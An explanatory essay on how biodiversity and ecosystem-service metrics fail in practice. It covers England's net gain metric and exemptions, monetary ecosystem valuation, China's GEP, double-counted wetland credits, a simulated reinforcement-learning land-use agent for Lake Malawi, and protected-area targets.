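Even the units depend on who does the survey. Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues (2025), in *England’s statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, tested how often ecologists agree about a habitat's condition. They showed photographs and videos of four common habitats to 155 ecologists who do or might do these assessments. An experienced ecologist had chosen each set of images to show either good or poor condition, and other experts had checked the choice.

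The participants recognised poor habitat more reliably than good habitat, except for scrub. Even when the researchers also accepted "moderate" for good habitat, the estimated chance of a correct answer was only 53% for neutral grassland and 74% for modified grassland. Training and years of experience made no detectable difference, though the survey measured both crudely.

These mistakes affect what a developer owes. A hectare of neutral grassland in good condition is worth 12 units, so a developer who builds on it must provide 13.2. If the assessor wrongly marks its condition as moderate, it counts as 8 units and the developer owes 8.8, a third less. No later survey can correct the error, because the meadow is gone. Marking poor habitat too high would increase what the developer owes, but the participants made that mistake less often.

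Random errors can also create false gains. Salamanca Leon and colleagues simulated ecologists surveying 10,000 parcels twice, using error rates from the test. For unchanged neutral and modified grassland in good condition, the recorded gain averaged more than 10%.

This happens because the percentage change is measured against the first score. Suppose an assessor marks a good meadow as moderate in the first survey and correctly as good in the second. Its condition score rises from 2 to 3, a gain of 50%. If the same mistake happens in the second survey instead, the score falls from 3 to 2, a loss of 33%. The two mistakes are equally likely, so they average out to a gain of about 8%. Confusing good with poor has a much larger effect, producing either a gain of 200% or a loss of 67%.

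Adding up the units from all the parcels before calculating the percentage removes this second bias, because assessors mark down similar numbers of meadows in each survey. A national total would therefore be less misleading than an average of the gains at individual sites, but it would not remove the first problem, in which an assessor undervalues a good meadow and the developer then builds on it.

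The test's obvious weakness is that participants judged pictures instead of visiting the field. Most who answered "don't know" said they needed to see the site or have clearer images. Two of the researchers work for an engineering firm that carries out net gain assessments, which gives them practical knowledge of the work and a commercial interest in it. But *How variation among field assessments can affect biodiversity offset outcomes* (2025), which used real surveys outside England, also found that differences between assessors caused an average variation of 19% in the credits for damage and 34% in the credits for gains. Some assessors scored consistently higher or lower than others.

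None of this requires dishonesty, but the metric leaves room for it. The developer usually pays the ecologist, and the Royal Society warns that under-resourced planning authorities rely on that ecologist's judgement. Habitat type is also open to dispute. Ecologists told the Bangor University team that ran the picture test that they struggle to distinguish poor neutral grassland from good modified grassland. Poor neutral grassland is worth 4 units per hectare and good modified grassland 6, so recording a field as neutral grassland, the more distinctive habitat, can reduce the number of units the developer must provide.

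Defra's simplified metric for small sites gives every habitat a fixed value to avoid disagreements about condition. This makes results more consistent but ignores real differences between a good meadow and a bad one. Salamanca Leon and colleagues prefer better training and clearer criteria, and suggest that AI could help by classifying drone or satellite images, with ecologists checking the results. Such a system might well give more consistent results than two ecologists would, but if its developers trained it on the present criteria, it would also mark down bare ground and thistles every time.

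## England: exemptions, promises and enforcement

England's metric affects wildlife only if a development falls under the 10% net gain rule and somebody creates the habitat the developer promised. Most applications in the rule's first year claimed an exemption. Early evidence suggests that developers put most of the promised habitat on their own sites, where councils have few ways to check it.

### From application to finished estate

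Suppose a developer wants to build forty houses on a pasture. The developer's ecologist surveys the field and scores it. Landscape architects draw a layout with a pond, trees and a strip of meadow, and the ecologist enters these habitats into the metric, along with the condition each should reach. If the council grants permission, it must also approve a plan showing the 10% gain before construction can start. Once people have moved in, a management company, a residents' association or the council takes over the open space.

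The council therefore accepts the units when the meadow has only been planned. According to the University of Oxford's *A snapshot of the performance of Biodiversity Net Gain in England* (2025), later safeguards depend on where the habitat is. If the developer buys units from a farmer, a legal agreement secures the habitat for the required 30 years and a public register lists it. On the developer's own site, only "significant" gains, such as a large area of valuable habitat, need a legal agreement. Smaller gains need neither an agreement nor an entry on the register.

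### More units on less land

Several councils adopted similar rules before the national rule. For *Exploring the ecological outcomes of mandatory biodiversity net gain* (2021), zu Ermgassen, Marsh and colleagues collected the assessments that developers submitted to six of these councils between January 2020 and February 2021. The assessments for about fifty projects, covering 1,000 hectares, were detailed enough to analyse.

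Together, the plans promised 20.5% more biodiversity units, about twice the gain the law now requires. They also reduced the area of open green space by 34%, the figure the Royal Society cites. If gardens and other urban land contributed no units, each remaining hectare would have to score about 1.8 times as much as before for both figures to hold. As in the wheat-field example, a smaller area of better habitat would replace a larger one, but the existing habitat would be lost immediately and the better habitat would take years to develop.

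Zu Ermgassen and colleagues did not claim to know whether wildlife would lose from this exchange, and they called for field tests of the metric like those that Marshall, Duffus and their colleagues later carried out. When ecologists first designed the metric in 2010, they recommended at least one hectare of new habitat for every hectare lost, so that promises of better condition could not make up for a smaller area. With such a minimum, however, developers might provide more land in worse condition.

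Developers planned to deliver 95% of the units on land they owned or managed, nearly all of it within the development. Only 4.5% were to come from elsewhere, compared with the government's central estimate of 25%. In housing schemes, almost half the units came from grassland and scrub on the estate.

### Why on-site promises are hard to enforce

Rampling, zu Ermgassen and colleagues extended the same database to July 2022, covering 152 larger developments, in *Achieving biodiversity net gain by addressing governance gaps underpinning ecological compensation policies* (2023). They estimated that 27% of all the units were at high risk of non-compliance. These units came from developers' promises to create better-condition habitats on site, which nobody was likely to monitor or enforce.

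English councils can act only on breaches they know about, and they have little money for routine inspections. Residents may well complain about a missing playground, but few would notice that a meadow had reached moderate condition instead of good. Even if someone complained, official guidance encourages councils to act only against "serious harm to a local public amenity", and a meadow that falls short of its target probably doesn't qualify. The slowest habitats also take 32 years to reach their target condition. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect a council to pursue a developer that long after the houses were built.

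The incentives make this worse. Defra's cost-benefit assessment, *Biodiversity net gain for nationally significant infrastructure projects* (2026), assumes that developers minimise costs and that on-site units are cheaper than units from elsewhere. If so, developers will favour on-site units, which have the weakest supervision. A developer can rely on them without planning to break a promise, and then have little reason to spend money on looking after the habitat.

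Councils also struggle to check the paperwork. About three-quarters had no ecologist on staff in 2019. Rampling and colleagues found the same simple error in the calculations for 21% of applications, and councils had approved half of those.

One remedy is to move more of the habitat off site, where legal agreements and the register apply. Rampling and colleagues estimated that this could increase demand for offsets fourfold. Landowners appear to have plenty to sell. As of June 2025, developers had bought less than 2% of the registered land, and by that September landowners had registered 112 sites, promising more than 4,000 hectares of new or improved habitat.

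### What was on 42 finished estates

In *Lost Nature*, Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite (2024) checked whether developers had kept earlier promises of this kind. In summer 2024 they visited 42 new housing estates in five council areas, with nearly 6,000 houses between them. Using each estate's planning documents, they walked every street and public space and looked for the trees, ponds, hedges, nest boxes and other features that the planning permission legally required.

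Researchers found 53% of the required features at new housing developments, or 34% excluding street trees. The University of Sheffield's *New housing developments failing to protect wildlife* reports that 83% of the hedgehog highways (small gaps in garden fences) and all of the insect boxes were missing.

The campaign group Wild Justice commissioned and published the audit, which had not been peer reviewed when the University of Oxford described it in *Property developers installing as few as half of promised ecological features*. The researchers recorded only whether each feature was present, and did not weigh how much it mattered to wildlife. Wild Justice's *Lost Nature Summary* (2025) adds that some features had been lost to poor maintenance, so developers had initially provided more than the 53% of promised features that the audit found.

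The audit also did not test the 10% rule, which was too new to have produced finished estates. But much of the on-site habitat under that rule depends on the same councils and planning enforcement. It is also harder to inspect, because judging a meadow's condition takes an ecologist, while anyone can see whether a fence has a gap in it. Given how many of the easy promises went unkept, there is little reason to expect developers to deliver this habitat more reliably.

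### Developments that leave the system

A developer with a valid exemption does not have to promise any net gain. *No more loopholes*, a February 2026 briefing from Wildlife and Countryside Link, a coalition of 90 nature and animal welfare organisations, reports that 86% of the applications approved in the rule's first year (69,500 of 80,400) claimed an exemption. The coalition took its figures from a June 2025 report by the consultancy eftec.

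The most common exemption was the "de minimis" one. It covers projects that affect less than 25 square metres of habitat, or less than 5 metres of a linear habitat such as a hedgerow, and no priority habitat, meaning the types listed in law as nationally important. About 56% of all applications claimed it, or about two-thirds of those that claimed any exemption. Applicants only had to state that they believed it applied, whereas complying with the rule required extensive evidence about the site. About 35% of developments larger than half a hectare claimed it, including some that covered several hectares.

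Wildlife and Countryside Link's figures don't establish its conclusion that most development is "falsely avoiding" the rule, because development on a large site can have almost no effect on habitat. Defra's *Government response and summary of responses* (April 2026) cites solar panels on an industrial building, extra storeys on a block of flats, and a petrol station converted to a charging station. Some of the exemption claims on large sites are probably false, but nobody can say how many, because applicants did not have to supply the evidence needed to check them.

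Signs of misuse are stronger for a separate exemption covering self-built and custom-built homes. Respondents to Defra's consultation cited figures from the Planning Portal, the national website for planning applications, showing that self-build and custom-build claims almost doubled in the five months after the rule became compulsory. Some of the increase may come from genuine self-builders who had no reason to identify themselves before, but a sudden change in how people wanted to build houses seems unlikely.

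### The 2026 reforms

In its April response, Defra said it would remove the self-build exemption and add one for sites of 0.2 hectares or less, unless the development affects priority habitat. FarmingUK's *Smaller farm buildings to escape mandatory BNG assessments* (2026) reports that the new rules took effect on 6 August. Defra argued that the BNG requirement had cost the smallest builders the most, proportionately, and that councils could now concentrate on larger schemes.

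Defra expected the change to exempt about half of the residential permissions previously subject to the rule, but only about 12% of the units that developers had to compensate for. *Small sites, big losses* (2026), an analysis by the local campaign group Bristol Tree Forum, found a similar pattern in 305 sites. Half were small enough for the exemption, but that half held only 9% of the units present before development. Counting applications therefore exaggerates how much habitat the exemption leaves out.

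However, the loss heavily affects trees. In the group's data, tree canopy equalled about 20% of the area of the small sites and 6% of the larger ones. An individual tree is not a priority habitat, so a builder on a small site can fell a mature garden oak without replacing it, unless a preservation order or local policy protects it.

Defra kept the de minimis exemption for now. Wildlife and Countryside Link had warned that having both exemptions would let more than 90% of applications avoid the rule. The coalition estimated that about 22,000 hectares would be exempt, and that closing the other exemptions would bring more than 38,000 hectares under the rule. If both estimates cover the same period, less than 60% of the land would be exempt, which is lower than the share of applications but still large for a policy meant to cover most development.

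Smaller developments still covered by the rule can now buy off-site units without first showing that they can't create habitat on site. This should move some promised habitat into the off-site market, which is better supervised, although Defra expects the small-site exemption to reduce demand in that market by about 10%.

RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) reports that the Budget of 28 October announced a further exemption, for housing on brownfield (previously developed) sites of up to 1.5 hectares. The RSPB, a bird conservation charity, objects that some brownfield land is rich in wildlife, such as Canvey Wick, a former oil refinery site with 3,200 species.

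The rule now also covers nationally significant infrastructure, such as power plants and major roads. Defra's *Biodiversity net gain* (2026) confirms that this extension took effect for new applications on 2 November, as planned. These projects use about 800 to 1,000 hectares of land a year. The rule does not cover projects that get consent by other routes, such as a special Act of Parliament.

Councils may still be able to ask for more than 10%. In August the government told them not to in national planning policy, but in November the Lifescape Project's *Lifescape secures significant clarifications from the Government* reported that the government had confirmed, after a legal challenge from the group, that councils' powers were unchanged.

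### What a perfect metric would fix

If England had a metric that measured wildlife exactly, it would show whether a small meadow makes up for a large field. The 34% loss of green space would then matter much less if the score still rose.

A perfect metric would also prevent unduly low scores for land before development, which reduce what the developer owes. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues gave seven grassland specialists the published survey information for 13 patches of grassland. The specialists agreed with the original assessment of both habitat type and condition only 31% of the time. The sample was too small for firm conclusions, and the disagreement doesn't prove that the original assessments were biased.

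A better metric would not remove optimism about the future. When the council approves the plan, the new meadow has not been sown, so its score can only be a forecast. A better metric could make that forecast easier to test later if someone returned to survey the site and the developer had to make up any shortfall.

Even a perfectly accurate metric would not stop developers from failing to create the habitat they promised. If a developer never digs a pond, the plan still shows the pond's units, so the remedy is inspection and enforcement.

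Lawful use of a threshold would continue too, because a builder with a 0.19-hectare plot never has to use the metric. Losses on such plots go uncounted, as they do in American wetlands outside federal protection. A threshold also gives developers a reason to split a larger scheme into several small ones, as some respondents to Defra's consultation feared they would. Councils could catch false claims of minimal impact, however, by requiring a metric calculation with every claim, as Wildlife and Countryside Link proposes.

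### Software that scores the plans

Software now computes units automatically and lets designers compare site layouts by score. Defra plans to replace its spreadsheet with an online service that includes interactive maps. It is also considering using image analysis to score small sites before development where no ecologist is required.

These tools could prevent many of the simple errors that Rampling and colleagues found. They also make it easy for developers to try dozens of layouts and keep the cheapest one that reaches 10%, which may well be the one where they promise excellent meadows on site. It is not yet clear whether the tools have changed what developers build, or made the results better or worse for wildlife. Finding out would require surveys of finished sites designed with and without them.

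## Ecosystem-service values, and an agent trained to maximise them

England's biodiversity units let a planner compare a meadow with a wood, but not with a road or a hospital. Ecosystem-service values are meant to make that possible by expressing nature's benefits in money, which a government can compare with the other costs and benefits of a decision. In 2026 a researcher trained an AI agent to rearrange land beside Lake Malawi to raise its ecosystem-service value. When that was the agent's only goal, it mainly added buildings. This result follows from how economists price ecosystem services.

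### How a hectare gets a price

The flood protection a marsh provides has no market price, so economists estimate its value indirectly. They may calculate the damage the marsh prevents or the cost of an artificial replacement. Doing this properly for one marsh takes a lot of local information, such as the tracks of past storms and the locations of nearby houses.

Benefit transfer avoids most of that work by borrowing values from places that somebody has already studied. In its basic form, it gives every hectare of one ecosystem type the same value:

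total value = sum over ecosystem types of (area × value per hectare)

If value estimates for marshes elsewhere average $1,000 per hectare per year, a government with 500 hectares of unstudied marsh records a value of $500,000 a year.

In 1997 the ecological economist Robert Costanza and twelve co-authors applied this method to the whole planet. They priced 17 services across 16 types of ecosystem and arrived at $33 trillion a year, more than the world's gross domestic product (GDP) at the time. *Changes in the global value of ecosystem services* (Costanza, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) updated the estimate using many more studies and put the total for 2011 at $125 trillion.

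Costanza and his co-authors call basic benefit transfer, which applies a fixed price per hectare to each type of ecosystem, a crude first approximation. Their average for swamps and floodplains is about $25,700 per hectare per year, but the underlying estimates range from about $3,000 to $105,000. A fixed price ignores scarcity, since the last hectare of forest in a district is valued the same as the first. They think valuing large or irreversible losses would require more elaborate models that simulate how ecosystems and economies affect each other.

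### Prices that rose while the reefs shrank

Inflation-adjusted values per hectare rose about eightfold on average between the two estimates, even though ecosystems had, if anything, become less healthy. Costanza and colleagues attribute most of the increase to new and more complete studies.

Coral reefs had one of the largest increases in value, from about $8,000 to $352,000 per hectare per year, mainly because economists had studied storm protection, erosion and recreation more. Over the same period, the estimated area of reef fell from 62 million to 28 million hectares. Multiplying area by price gives about $0.5 trillion a year for 1997 and $9.9 trillion for 2011. A government that used this total as its score would have reported a nearly twentyfold gain while more than half of the reef disappeared. Costanza and his co-authors avoid this mistake by applying the same prices to both years.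 At the newer prices, the result is a loss of $11.9 trillion a year.

The new studies also changed which land was worth most:

| Ecosystem type | 1997 value | 2014 value |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical forest | 2,769 | 5,382 |
| Grassland | 321 | 4,166 |
| Cropland | 126 | 5,567 |
| Urban land | None given | 6,661 |

*2007 dollars per hectare per year.*

On the first list, a hectare of tropical forest was worth 22 times as much as a hectare of cropland. On the second, it was worth slightly less than cropland and much less than urban land. Economists had hardly studied the services of farmland and towns in 1997, and several later studies filled the gap. The urban figure presumably reflects parks, gardens and street trees, because concrete supplies few ecosystem services, but anyone who borrows the figure also applies it to the concrete.

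### A forest beside a coffee farm

The ecologist Douglas McCauley gave the best-known example of a value that vanished in *Selling out on nature*, a 2006 commentary in *Nature*. Researchers had estimated that pollination by wild bees from two patches of forest was worth about $60,000 a year to a Costa Rican coffee farm. Soon afterwards the farm replaced its coffee with pineapple, which does not need the bees. The value of the forest's pollination fell to roughly zero, although the forest itself had not changed.

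Ecosystem-service values are meant to depend on people. Costanza and colleagues state that ecosystems provide no benefits to people unless people are there. A coastal marsh's value for storm protection depends on the houses behind it, so building more houses there can raise that value without improving the marsh. A country's population and income per head, along with the researchers' choice of valuation method, helped to explain why estimates for inland wetlands differed. Two identical marshes can therefore have very different monetary values. That makes sense for measuring what people gain, but it is a serious fault in an objective for an AI trustee acting for the marsh.

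McCauley also warned that conservation based on services is a bet against human ingenuity, because the case for protecting a forest weakens once somebody invents a cheaper substitute. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Trouble with Ecosystem Services* makes a similar point about land under heavy development pressure, where artificial substitutes often cost less than giving up farms or houses. Costanza and his co-authors reply that nature is sometimes cheaper, as when coastal marshes protect against hurricanes more cost-effectively than built levees. Both claims can be true in different places, in which case a marsh's survival may depend on the local price of a levee.

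The main reply to McCauley came from Reid, Mooney and colleagues (2006), who argued in *Nature* that conservation had long relied on appeals to nature's intrinsic value and that these had plainly not been enough, especially in poor regions where people put survival first. This is a strong reason to tell a finance ministry what its wetlands' services are worth, but a weaker reason to make the resulting figure anyone's only goal. Costanza and his co-authors don't propose that. They want several approaches used side by side, and describe the global total as useful mainly for raising awareness. However, they list land-use planning among the suitable uses of ecosystem values, and think it needs only low to medium precision.

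### Ecosystem value in officials' appraisals

China has made ecosystem value a target for some of its local officials. *Gross ecosystem product (GEP)* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) defines GEP as the total money value of the final goods and services that ecosystems supply in an area. The designers of GEP modelled it on GDP.

Sixth Tone's *GEP, a Green Alternative to GDP, Gaining Ground in China* describes how the city of Shenzhen calculates GEP. The city adds up the value of products with a market price, such as crops and fish; services without one, such as carbon storage; and benefits from culture, tourism and better health. Shenzhen's stated aim in 2021 was to increase GDP without letting GEP shrink.

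Researchers valued the ecosystems of Pu'er, a largely rural area in the south-west, at nearly 506 billion yuan ($77 billion) for 2016. The city then wrote GEP into the performance reviews of local officials, who had to maintain or increase it. Dialogue Earth reports research that found that city authorities elsewhere also use GEP to assess county administrators, and that governments could use it to audit officials leaving their posts. *County green transformation* (Liu, Jin and Cheng, 2025) reports that 36 districts and counties were carrying out GEP assessments by the start of 2025.

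An official whose career depends on GEP has an obvious reason to inflate the reported figure and many ways to do it. Services without a market price made up 87% of Pu'er's total, so the result depends heavily on the choice of prices and models. Scholars told Sixth Tone that detailed data are often missing and that it would be hard to decide which locality deserves credit for a river basin that crosses several provinces.

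There nevertheless seems to be no documented case of anyone manipulating GEP. Manipulation may be rare because the stakes are often low. Local leaders mostly decide how much weight GEP gets, and in Hinggan League, in Inner Mongolia, the government calculated the figure without using it in decisions. Manipulation may also be hard for outsiders to detect. Green GDP, an earlier Chinese measure that subtracted environmental costs from ordinary GDP, failed because too few officials wanted it. It began as a pilot in 2004 and had faded from public debate by about 2010, after poor implementation, disputes over the method and little enthusiasm from local governments.

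GEP also has a fault that does not depend on anyone being dishonest. Natural Capital Alliance's *Gross Ecosystem Product (GEP) (China)* reports that the United Nations Statistical Commission has adopted GEP into the UN's system of ecosystem accounts. That system records the area and condition of ecosystems separately from the services they supply. It values those services at exchange prices, the prices buyers would pay sellers in a market, which is a narrower measure than total benefit to people.

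A Chinese paper, *Could GEP Accounting Represent the Monetary Accounting for Ecosystem Product*, compares China's practice with these UN standards. It concludes that GEP counts too many things, prices them too high and does not subtract the damage that supplying the services does to ecosystems. A county that doubles its fish catch can therefore report a higher GEP even though fewer fish remain for the next year. The paper recommends following the UN's rules more closely, but even accurate accounts would value the fish for their use to people.

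### Paying for forests that nobody would clear

Governments also use these values to justify payments for ecosystem services, which pay landholders to keep or improve ecosystems that benefit others. China calls much of this ecological compensation. *Evaluation of the incorporation of gross ecosystem product into performance appraisals* (Jin, Liu and Kong, 2019) argued that the existing checks on such payments were flawed, and that judging recipients by GEP would encourage them to supply more services.

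That depends on what the payment rewards. If it is based on a forest's total value, the owner of a remote forest that nobody wants to clear can collect a large sum for doing nothing. If it is based on a change in value, somebody has to forecast what would have happened without the money, which is the problem that undermined avoided-loss offsets in Australia.

Costa Rica's national programme, which dates from the late 1990s, had this difficulty. Sánchez-Azofeifa and colleagues (2007) found that deforestation between 1997 and 2000 was not significantly lower in areas that received payments, possibly because earlier conservation policies had already reduced clearing. A randomised trial in Uganda, where landowners were felling trees quickly, had a better result. Jayachandran and colleagues (2017) reported that tree cover fell by about 4% over two years in villages where owners could receive payments,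 and by about 9% in the other villages. The payments seem to have worked there, as the Ambatovy mine's offsets did, because the forest was under real threat.

### The same 46 acres, sold twice

Listing an ecosystem's services separately also makes it possible to sell them separately. North Carolina requires developers to offset damage to wetlands and, in some river basins, the nitrogen and phosphorus their projects add to the water. One restored wetland can provide habitat and filter out nutrients, so its owner may want to sell a credit for each service.

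In 2000 North Carolina's transport department bought wetland credits from a restoration firm, Environmental Banc and Exchange, to make up for future road building. Eight years later, the state's water quality regulator certified some of the same land for nutrient credits. Another state agency then paid the firm $910,920 in 2009. *Department of Environment and Natural Resources Mitigation Credit Determinations* (2009), by the General Assembly's Program Evaluation Division, traced $698,372 of this to 46 acres on two sites that had already produced credits for the transport department. It concluded that this part of the payment bought no additional environmental benefit.

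A road that destroys a wetland removes its filtering as well as its habitat. The restored wetland replaces both, so the first sale had already used up the new filtering. Selling that filtering again allowed other developments to add nutrients to the Neuse River basin without anyone removing more. The 46 acres supplied credits for 104,580 pounds of nutrients this way, and the firm still had about 41,000 overlapping credits to sell.

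The firm hadn't broken a rule, because none directly covered its case. The regulator had relied on an earlier policy that let stream restoration and the planted strips beside streams share credit. A competitor objected in November 2008, almost a year before the payment. The regulator stopped approving such overlaps but honoured the ones it had already certified. An official in the environment department later told legislators that using an established site made the credits cheaper and cost taxpayers nothing extra. The credits may well have been cheaper, but only because they required no new wetland.

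This was a baseline error. The restored wetland may have filtered nutrients as claimed, but the second buyer should have compared it with the wetland that the first buyer had already paid for. The September 2024 text of the North Carolina Administrative Code bars nutrient and wetland credits from covering the same area, but still allows stream and nutrient credits to overlap in restored forest within 50 feet of a stream bank.

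### An agent on the shore of Lake Malawi

In *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, Yao (2026) used ecosystem-service value to train an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. Lake Malawi has more than 1,000 species of cichlid fish found nowhere else and supports the livelihoods of over five million people.

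The simulation covers a 25-by-25-kilometre square on the western shore. Water fills 45% of it, crops 24.5%, rangeland about 20%, built land 8% and trees 0.3%. Yao divided the map into 25-hectare cells and trained the agent on patches of 100 cells. At each step the agent picks a cell and converts up to five hectares from one land use to another. It can take up to 500 steps, enough to convert an entire patch. It cannot alter water or wetland, or put new crops or buildings in cells next to the water.

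Yao took the relative prices from Costanza's 2014 list and scaled them to a local study, which had valued a wetland in southern Malawi at $554 per hectare per year. The program then rescaled everything so that the most valuable land type, wetland, scored 1:

| Land use | Dollars per hectare per year | Rescaled value |
|---|---|---|
| Crops with uplift (third run only) | 332 | 0.29 |
| Built land | 295 | 0.26 |
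| Crops without uplift (first two runs) | 246 | 0.22 |
| Trees | 238 | 0.21 |
| Rangeland | 184 | 0.16 |
| Bare ground | 0 | 0 |

The rescaling removes the local study's effect. If the wetland's value in that study had been $5,540, every dollar figure would be ten times higher, but the rescaled values would be the same. So the agent's preferences among land uses came from global averages and, in the third run, from the uplift for crops.

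The reward for each step is the change in the patch's total value:

reward = total value after the step − total value before it

total value = ecological value + spatial value

The ecological value is the share of each cell under each land use, multiplied by that land use's rescaled value and summed. The spatial value depends on where the land uses are. Yao compared three runs. The first rewarded ecological value alone, the second added spatial value, and the third also raised the price of crops.

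### Value alone leads to buildings

In the first run the agent aggressively expanded built land, and Yao judged the plan ecologically unrealistic. Close-up maps of three small areas show many cells rising from 0.16, the value of rangeland, to 0.26, the value of built land.

The price list made this the best strategy. Turning a hectare of rangeland into trees adds $54 a year, but turning it into buildings adds $111. Felling a hectare of trees to build on it adds $57. The price of a hectare does not depend on its neighbours or on how much similar land remains, so the highest-scoring plan puts every available hectare to the permitted use with the highest price. The prices also fit the better survival of crops than rangeland in this run, because building on a hectare of crops adds only $49.

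The agent did what the prices rewarded and did not find a flaw in the simulation that Yao had overlooked. If Yao had used the relative prices from 1997, trees would have ranked first by a wide margin, and the same agent would have had reason to plant a forest, even though the trees and the lake would have been the same.

### How the spatial terms restrained building

The second run rewarded clusters of the same land use. For each of crops, built land and trees, the program multiplies the share in every cell by the combined shares in the four neighbouring cells. It adds these products together and takes a logarithm:

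clustering score = ln(1 + sum of the products)

Yao gave this score a weight of 4 for crops, 2 for built land and 1 for trees. Next to the water, there is also a penalty for crops and buildings, with a weight that rises to 6 during training, and a bonus for trees, with a weight of 5.

These weights favour clustered buildings over clustered trees, so it may seem odd that they restrained building. The explanation lies in the logarithm, which gives most of the bonus to the first part of each cluster. Covering half of a patch with buildings earns 87% of the clustering bonus for covering all of it, so the other half can earn more under something else. The totals below apply Yao's formula and second-run prices to a patch of 100 cells away from the water, with each land use in one solid block:

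| Plan for the patch | Ecological value | Clustering bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cells built, 40 crops, 20 trees | 23.4 | 33.4 | 56.8 |
| Half built, half crops | 24.0 | 30.8 | 54.8 |
| All built | 26.0 | 11.8 | 37.8 |
| All trees | 21.0 | 5.9 | 26.9 |
| All rangeland | 16.0 | 0 | 16.0 |

A mixture easily scores highest, which fits Yao's observation that built land grew in clusters, forest became more continuous and trees increased along the shore. But the revised reward is still higher for a patch full of buildings than for an unbroken forest, and it is lowest for intact rangeland. The terms fixed the sprawl Yao saw in the first run but did not correct the order of the prices.

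### A 35% uplift moves the plan to cropland

For the third run, Yao multiplied the price of crops by 1.35 to represent regenerative agriculture, which aims to restore soil while producing food. This raised the value of crops from $49 per hectare below that of built land to $37 above it. The main conversion was now from rangeland and bare ground to cropland, and built land grew less.

Crops already had the largest clustering weight in the second run, yet the agent had left them at a moderate level. They covered nearly half of the land it could alter, so much of their clustering bonus was already in place and expanding them further added less. The choice between crops and buildings was fairly close, so a higher price could change it.

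The simulation does not include farming methods, so the agent cannot choose to farm regeneratively, and a hectare of ordinary maize gets the same 35% uplift as a hectare of carefully managed soil. If the uplift is too high, the agent will convert rangeland for a benefit that may never appear. England's metric has the opposite fault, since it gives every wheat field the same low score however the farmer treats it.

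### How far the experiment goes

Yao tested one small area in simulation, so nobody knows how the agent would behave on other landscapes. Yao also compares the three runs only qualitatively, describing building as "aggressive" or "clustered" and ecological realism as "low" or "high", without giving the number of hectares converted in each run. The change from buildings to crops is believable because it follows from the prices, but its size is uncertain.

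Yao rates the final plan's ecological realism as high and calls the approach a promising proof of concept. Clustered forest and trees along the shore may well be improvements. However, the experiment measured no wildlife, and the plan replaces large areas of rangeland with crops beside a lake already under pressure from expanding farms. The penalty for crops and buildings applies only in cells next to the water, so the agent is not penalised for a new field one cell further inland, even if fertiliser from it reaches the fish.

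As a safeguard, the simulation was supposed to stop if the land's evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants return to the air, fell too far. Yao set the limit at a fall of 100%, so the safeguard could not have worked. Even the most extreme change available, replacing trees entirely with bare ground, would reduce evapotranspiration by only about 37%.

The trained agent raised total value less than a simple program that always took the step with the highest immediate reward. On 24 test patches, the agent gained 8.5 points on average and the program nearly 13. The two ended with almost the same ecological value, and most of the difference in total value came from the spatial terms. The agent left more crops and buildings beside the water, and Yao suggests this was probably because its view of the map did not show where the water was.

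## Protected-area targets, the Red List and an AI reserve planner

When a government creates a nature reserve, no developer buys credits from it in return for permission to destroy a wood, so the financial reasons for inflating an offset score don't apply. But governments still want to show progress, usually with a number. Their experience helps to separate the effects of a market from the effects of having a target.

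### From 17% to 30%

In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty, agreed to protect 17% of the world's land and 10% of its sea by 2020. In December 2022 they raised the goal to 30% of each by 2030. Both targets cover the quality of protection as well as the area. The 2010 target called for well-managed, well-connected reserves that represented the full range of ecosystems. The 2022 target requires the 30% to be "effectively conserved and managed" and "equitably governed" (Klimmek, 2026).

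Governments have much better data on area than on quality. SPREP, an environmental agency for the Pacific islands, reports that protected and conserved areas covered 17.6% of the world's land in 2024, less than half a percentage point more than in 2020. Governments had therefore reached the land target by about the 2020 deadline, but they took six years longer to reach 10% of the sea, according to the International Union for Conservation of Nature's *World reaches milestone for nature* (2026). It also reports that areas with a reported assessment of their management covered only 1.3% of the ocean.

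Mongabay's *10% of the ocean is protected now just 20% more to go* (2026) cites a stricter count, in which about 3.3% of the ocean is fully or highly protected from extraction and other damaging activities. By that standard, two-thirds of the sea that governments count towards the target is weakly protected.

### Large, cheap and out of the way

Suppose a country is 100,000 hectares short of its target. It could protect 100,000 hectares of lowland forest that farmers are clearing, which would mean compensating the farmers and paying for rangers. Or it could protect the same area of high, stony desert that nobody wants. Both choices would meet the target, but only the first would prevent much damage.

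Barnes, Glew and colleagues argued in *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* (2018) that area targets encourage the second choice. They attributed this to Goodhart's law, and compared counting area to judging a health service by its number of beds without checking whether it has doctors or the patients survive.

They also expect other problems. A government may declare "paper parks" that have no staff, or weaken its existing reserves by spreading the same budget over more land. Once it passes the threshold, the pressure to do more disappears, however little its reserves have achieved. These problems can arise even under a minister who sincerely wants to protect nature, because that minister also has a limited budget and a deadline.

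There is good evidence that reserves tend to be in the wrong places. Joppa and Pfaff (2009) found that, across 147 countries, protected land was generally higher, steeper and farther from roads and cities than other land. Barnes and colleagues cite research showing that, over about a decade, new reserves made the global network only slightly more representative of the world's ecosystems, and no more so than if governments had placed them at random. More than a quarter of land ecoregions (areas with a distinct set of species and conditions) and half of marine ones had less than 5% of their area protected. Venter and colleagues (2014) found that reserves did not adequately cover 85% of threatened vertebrate species.

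According to Rainforest Trust's *Protecting the right 30% by 2030*, reserves reduce habitat loss on average, but the results vary widely. In a 2011 study, Joppa and Pfaff compared reserves with unprotected land that had similar slopes, soils and access. Protection reduced the loss of natural vegetation in about three-quarters of countries. But in about 80% of countries, allowing for location cut the estimated benefit by half or more, because much of the protected land would have kept its vegetation anyway.

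This evidence doesn't show that the targets caused the problem. Joppa and Pfaff's first study came out before governments agreed on the 17% target, and governments have always found it easier to protect land that nobody else wants. A more defensible claim is that an area target rewards governments for choosing such land and makes the results look like success.

Barnes and colleagues accept that area is a simple, objective target that is comparable between countries and cheap to measure, and that it motivated governments to create reserves. A vaguer goal might have achieved less. FAO's *Conservation needs targets that can be measured* (2026) summarises a review of whether the current targets are clear enough to show what is working. Barnes and colleagues also want measurable targets, but for results rather than area. For forest reserves, they suggest estimating how much deforestation each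 one prevents by comparing it with similar unprotected land, and they would stop treating greater coverage as progress.

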